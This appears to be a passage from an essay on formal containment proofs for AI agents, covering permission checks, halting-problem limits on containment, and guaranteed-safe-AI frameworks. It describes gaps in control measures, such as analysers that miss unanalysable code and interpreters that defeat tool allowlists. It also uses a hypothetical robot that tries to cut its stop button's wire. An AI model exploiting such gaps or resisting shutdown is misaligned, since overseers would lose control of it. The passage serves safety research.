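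One part of the method examines sequences of requests only up to a fixed length. With ten capabilities and eight steps, there are about 214 million sequences to check. An inductive set, the kind of certificate used for the hatch, would cover sequences of every length.

A guarantee about declared capabilities can be weaker than it sounds. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) proves that a skill which passes a program called SkillFortify cannot exceed the capabilities it declares, but the proof covers only the kinds of behaviour that the analysis models. In a test on 270 malicious skills and 270 harmless ones, SkillFortify raised no false alarms and had an F1 score of 96.15%, which implies that it missed 20 of the malicious skills. The lack of false alarms is convenient for most users, but the missed skills matter more for containment.

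An analyser meant for safety proofs should treat any code it cannot analyse as capable of anything, because such gaps are easy to overlook. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of a static analyser on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The analyser detected both of the servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it couldn't properly analyse. Running the servers in a sandbox exposed the seven it had missed.

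When several agents work together, one may influence what another does. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent without access to sensitive data may still be authorized to approve someone else's access. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the second can read something the first can write, or if the two can communicate, then counts the permissions of every agent the arrows lead to.

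However, the graph includes an arrow only if its potential influence reaches a threshold that the company chooses. This helps people concentrate on the largest risks, but a real route may pass through an omitted arrow. Engineers who wanted a proof would have to set the threshold to zero. Parisel presents the method as a way to find risky configurations and illustrates it with an example, not measurements from a working system.

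Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, instead check permissions at the moment of action. Their system allows an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to take that action. They separate their proof from its assumptions more clearly than most papers in this area. They prove that no action can escape this rule under five assumptions, including that every action passes through the check and that the records of who influenced what are accurate. They also search finite models of their system exhaustively up to a limit, and state that the results are about those models.

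### Does the halting problem rule out containment?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no program can contain an AI far more capable than the best human minds. Like Nayebi's result for corrigibility, the proof relies on the halting problem. A program might run some computation and do harm only if that computation finishes, so a checker that could always predict the harm could also predict whether any computation halts, which no program can do. The paper adds that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, so the impossibility applies to it.

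*SoK* (2025) applies the argument to permissions. It states that predicting whether a language-model agent will take a particular sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem, and concludes that nobody can measure the risk in advance.

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge point out that the theorem is about a single procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers want to know about one particular program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The researchers also suggest designing AI systems that don't run arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes building systems from a finite set of operations with proven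 properties, instead of checking an arbitrary system afterwards.

The distinction between every program and one program is correct, but developers have mostly not followed the design advice, and today's agents routinely write and run code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that an allowlist of tools doesn't restore decidability if one of them is an interpreter, because the agent can give the interpreter any program as data. One response is to restrict the code itself. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents write in a version of Scala whose compiler tracks what each piece of code can access. The agents performed about as well as before, and the compiler reliably blocked information leaks and malicious side effects.

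A containment proof can also leave the agent's computation unrestricted. Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem assumes that the program has a harmful operation available. Engineers can try to remove that operation or to prove that the agent can never use it.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program keeps the safe shut if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. That is an open problem, so nobody can currently certify the program from its code. If the robot in the hatch example ran the same search and tried to cut the wire on finding such a number, it would fail, because the hatch proof covers every sequence of the four commands.

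This approach rejects some harmless agents. If the hatch had no spring, the test would find a plan for cutting the wire and reject the robot, even if the robot's program would never use that plan. Containment depends on what an agent can do, and *SoK* is right that what it will do may be impossible to predict. Pérez-Acle reaches a similar compromise for programs. Someone deciding which programs may run needs only a checkable list that includes all those that must run and none that must not, rather than a correct verdict on every program.

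Making the agent finite doesn't solve the prediction problem in practice. Franco and Gershenson prove that safety becomes decidable if the agent's memory of the conversation, the size of stored values and the running time of its tools are all limited, but deciding it is PSPACE-complete. The answer can also require a huge number of tests. If the agent remembers *L* entries, each a whole number from 0 to *B*, a checker that can only observe the agent's responses may need

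(*B* + 1)ᴸ + *L* − 1

observations. With just ten entries from 0 to 9, that is 10,000,000,009. A containment proof avoids this calculation because its action model describes the agent's surroundings and not its memory.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the proposal to restrict the system. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think it can't work for a superintelligence that takes the state of the world as its input and helps with epidemics or climate change. Their theorem doesn't establish this, but the objection seriously challenges the coverage premise. An agent that advises on epidemics acts through everyone who follows its advice. Franco and Gershenson compare a person who reads and follows such advice to an interpreter running a program. An accurate model therefore has to include whatever those people can do, which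 would make almost any fact that people can change reachable.

The halting problem therefore doesn't rule out containment proofs, but the more useful an agent is, the harder it may be to model everything it can cause. Engineers can still protect a few facts with barriers that work whatever people decide, as the maintenance rule does.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general programme for proofs of this kind. As Franco and Gershenson summarise it, a guaranteed safe system has a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that model. The method described here is a small, discrete case:

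| Guaranteed safe AI | Containment proof |
|---|---|
| World model | The action model and its starting states |
| Safety specification | The claim that the protected fact never changes |
| Verifier | A reachability test, and a checker for its certificate |

Franco and Gershenson object that such approaches can ensure safety only if people can specify the danger. A proof that the agent cannot cut the stop button's wire does not protect against a danger that nobody thought to specify. This objection is strong against a claim that a system is safe in general, but weaker against a claim about one wire, which the engineers can specify exactly. For that claim, the world model is harder to get right than the specification.

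The verifier may be easier to improve, because AI can write proofs and a program can check them. For example, AI wrote almost all of the lines that extended Wang and Abdulaziz's verified system to numerical quantities, and Isabelle checked them.

Proofs about software are still conditional. For instance, a proof that the robot's controller never crashes might cover only inputs up to a certain size.

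Software is also unusually well suited to proof because, unlike a hatch, an office or an operator, it has source code that defines what it does. Easier software proofs would help with containment mainly where software enforces a line of the action model. For example, engineers could prove that the robot's controller passes on only the four listed commands, or that every restart cancels the agent's right to edit the stop service, but they would still have to test the spring by hand.
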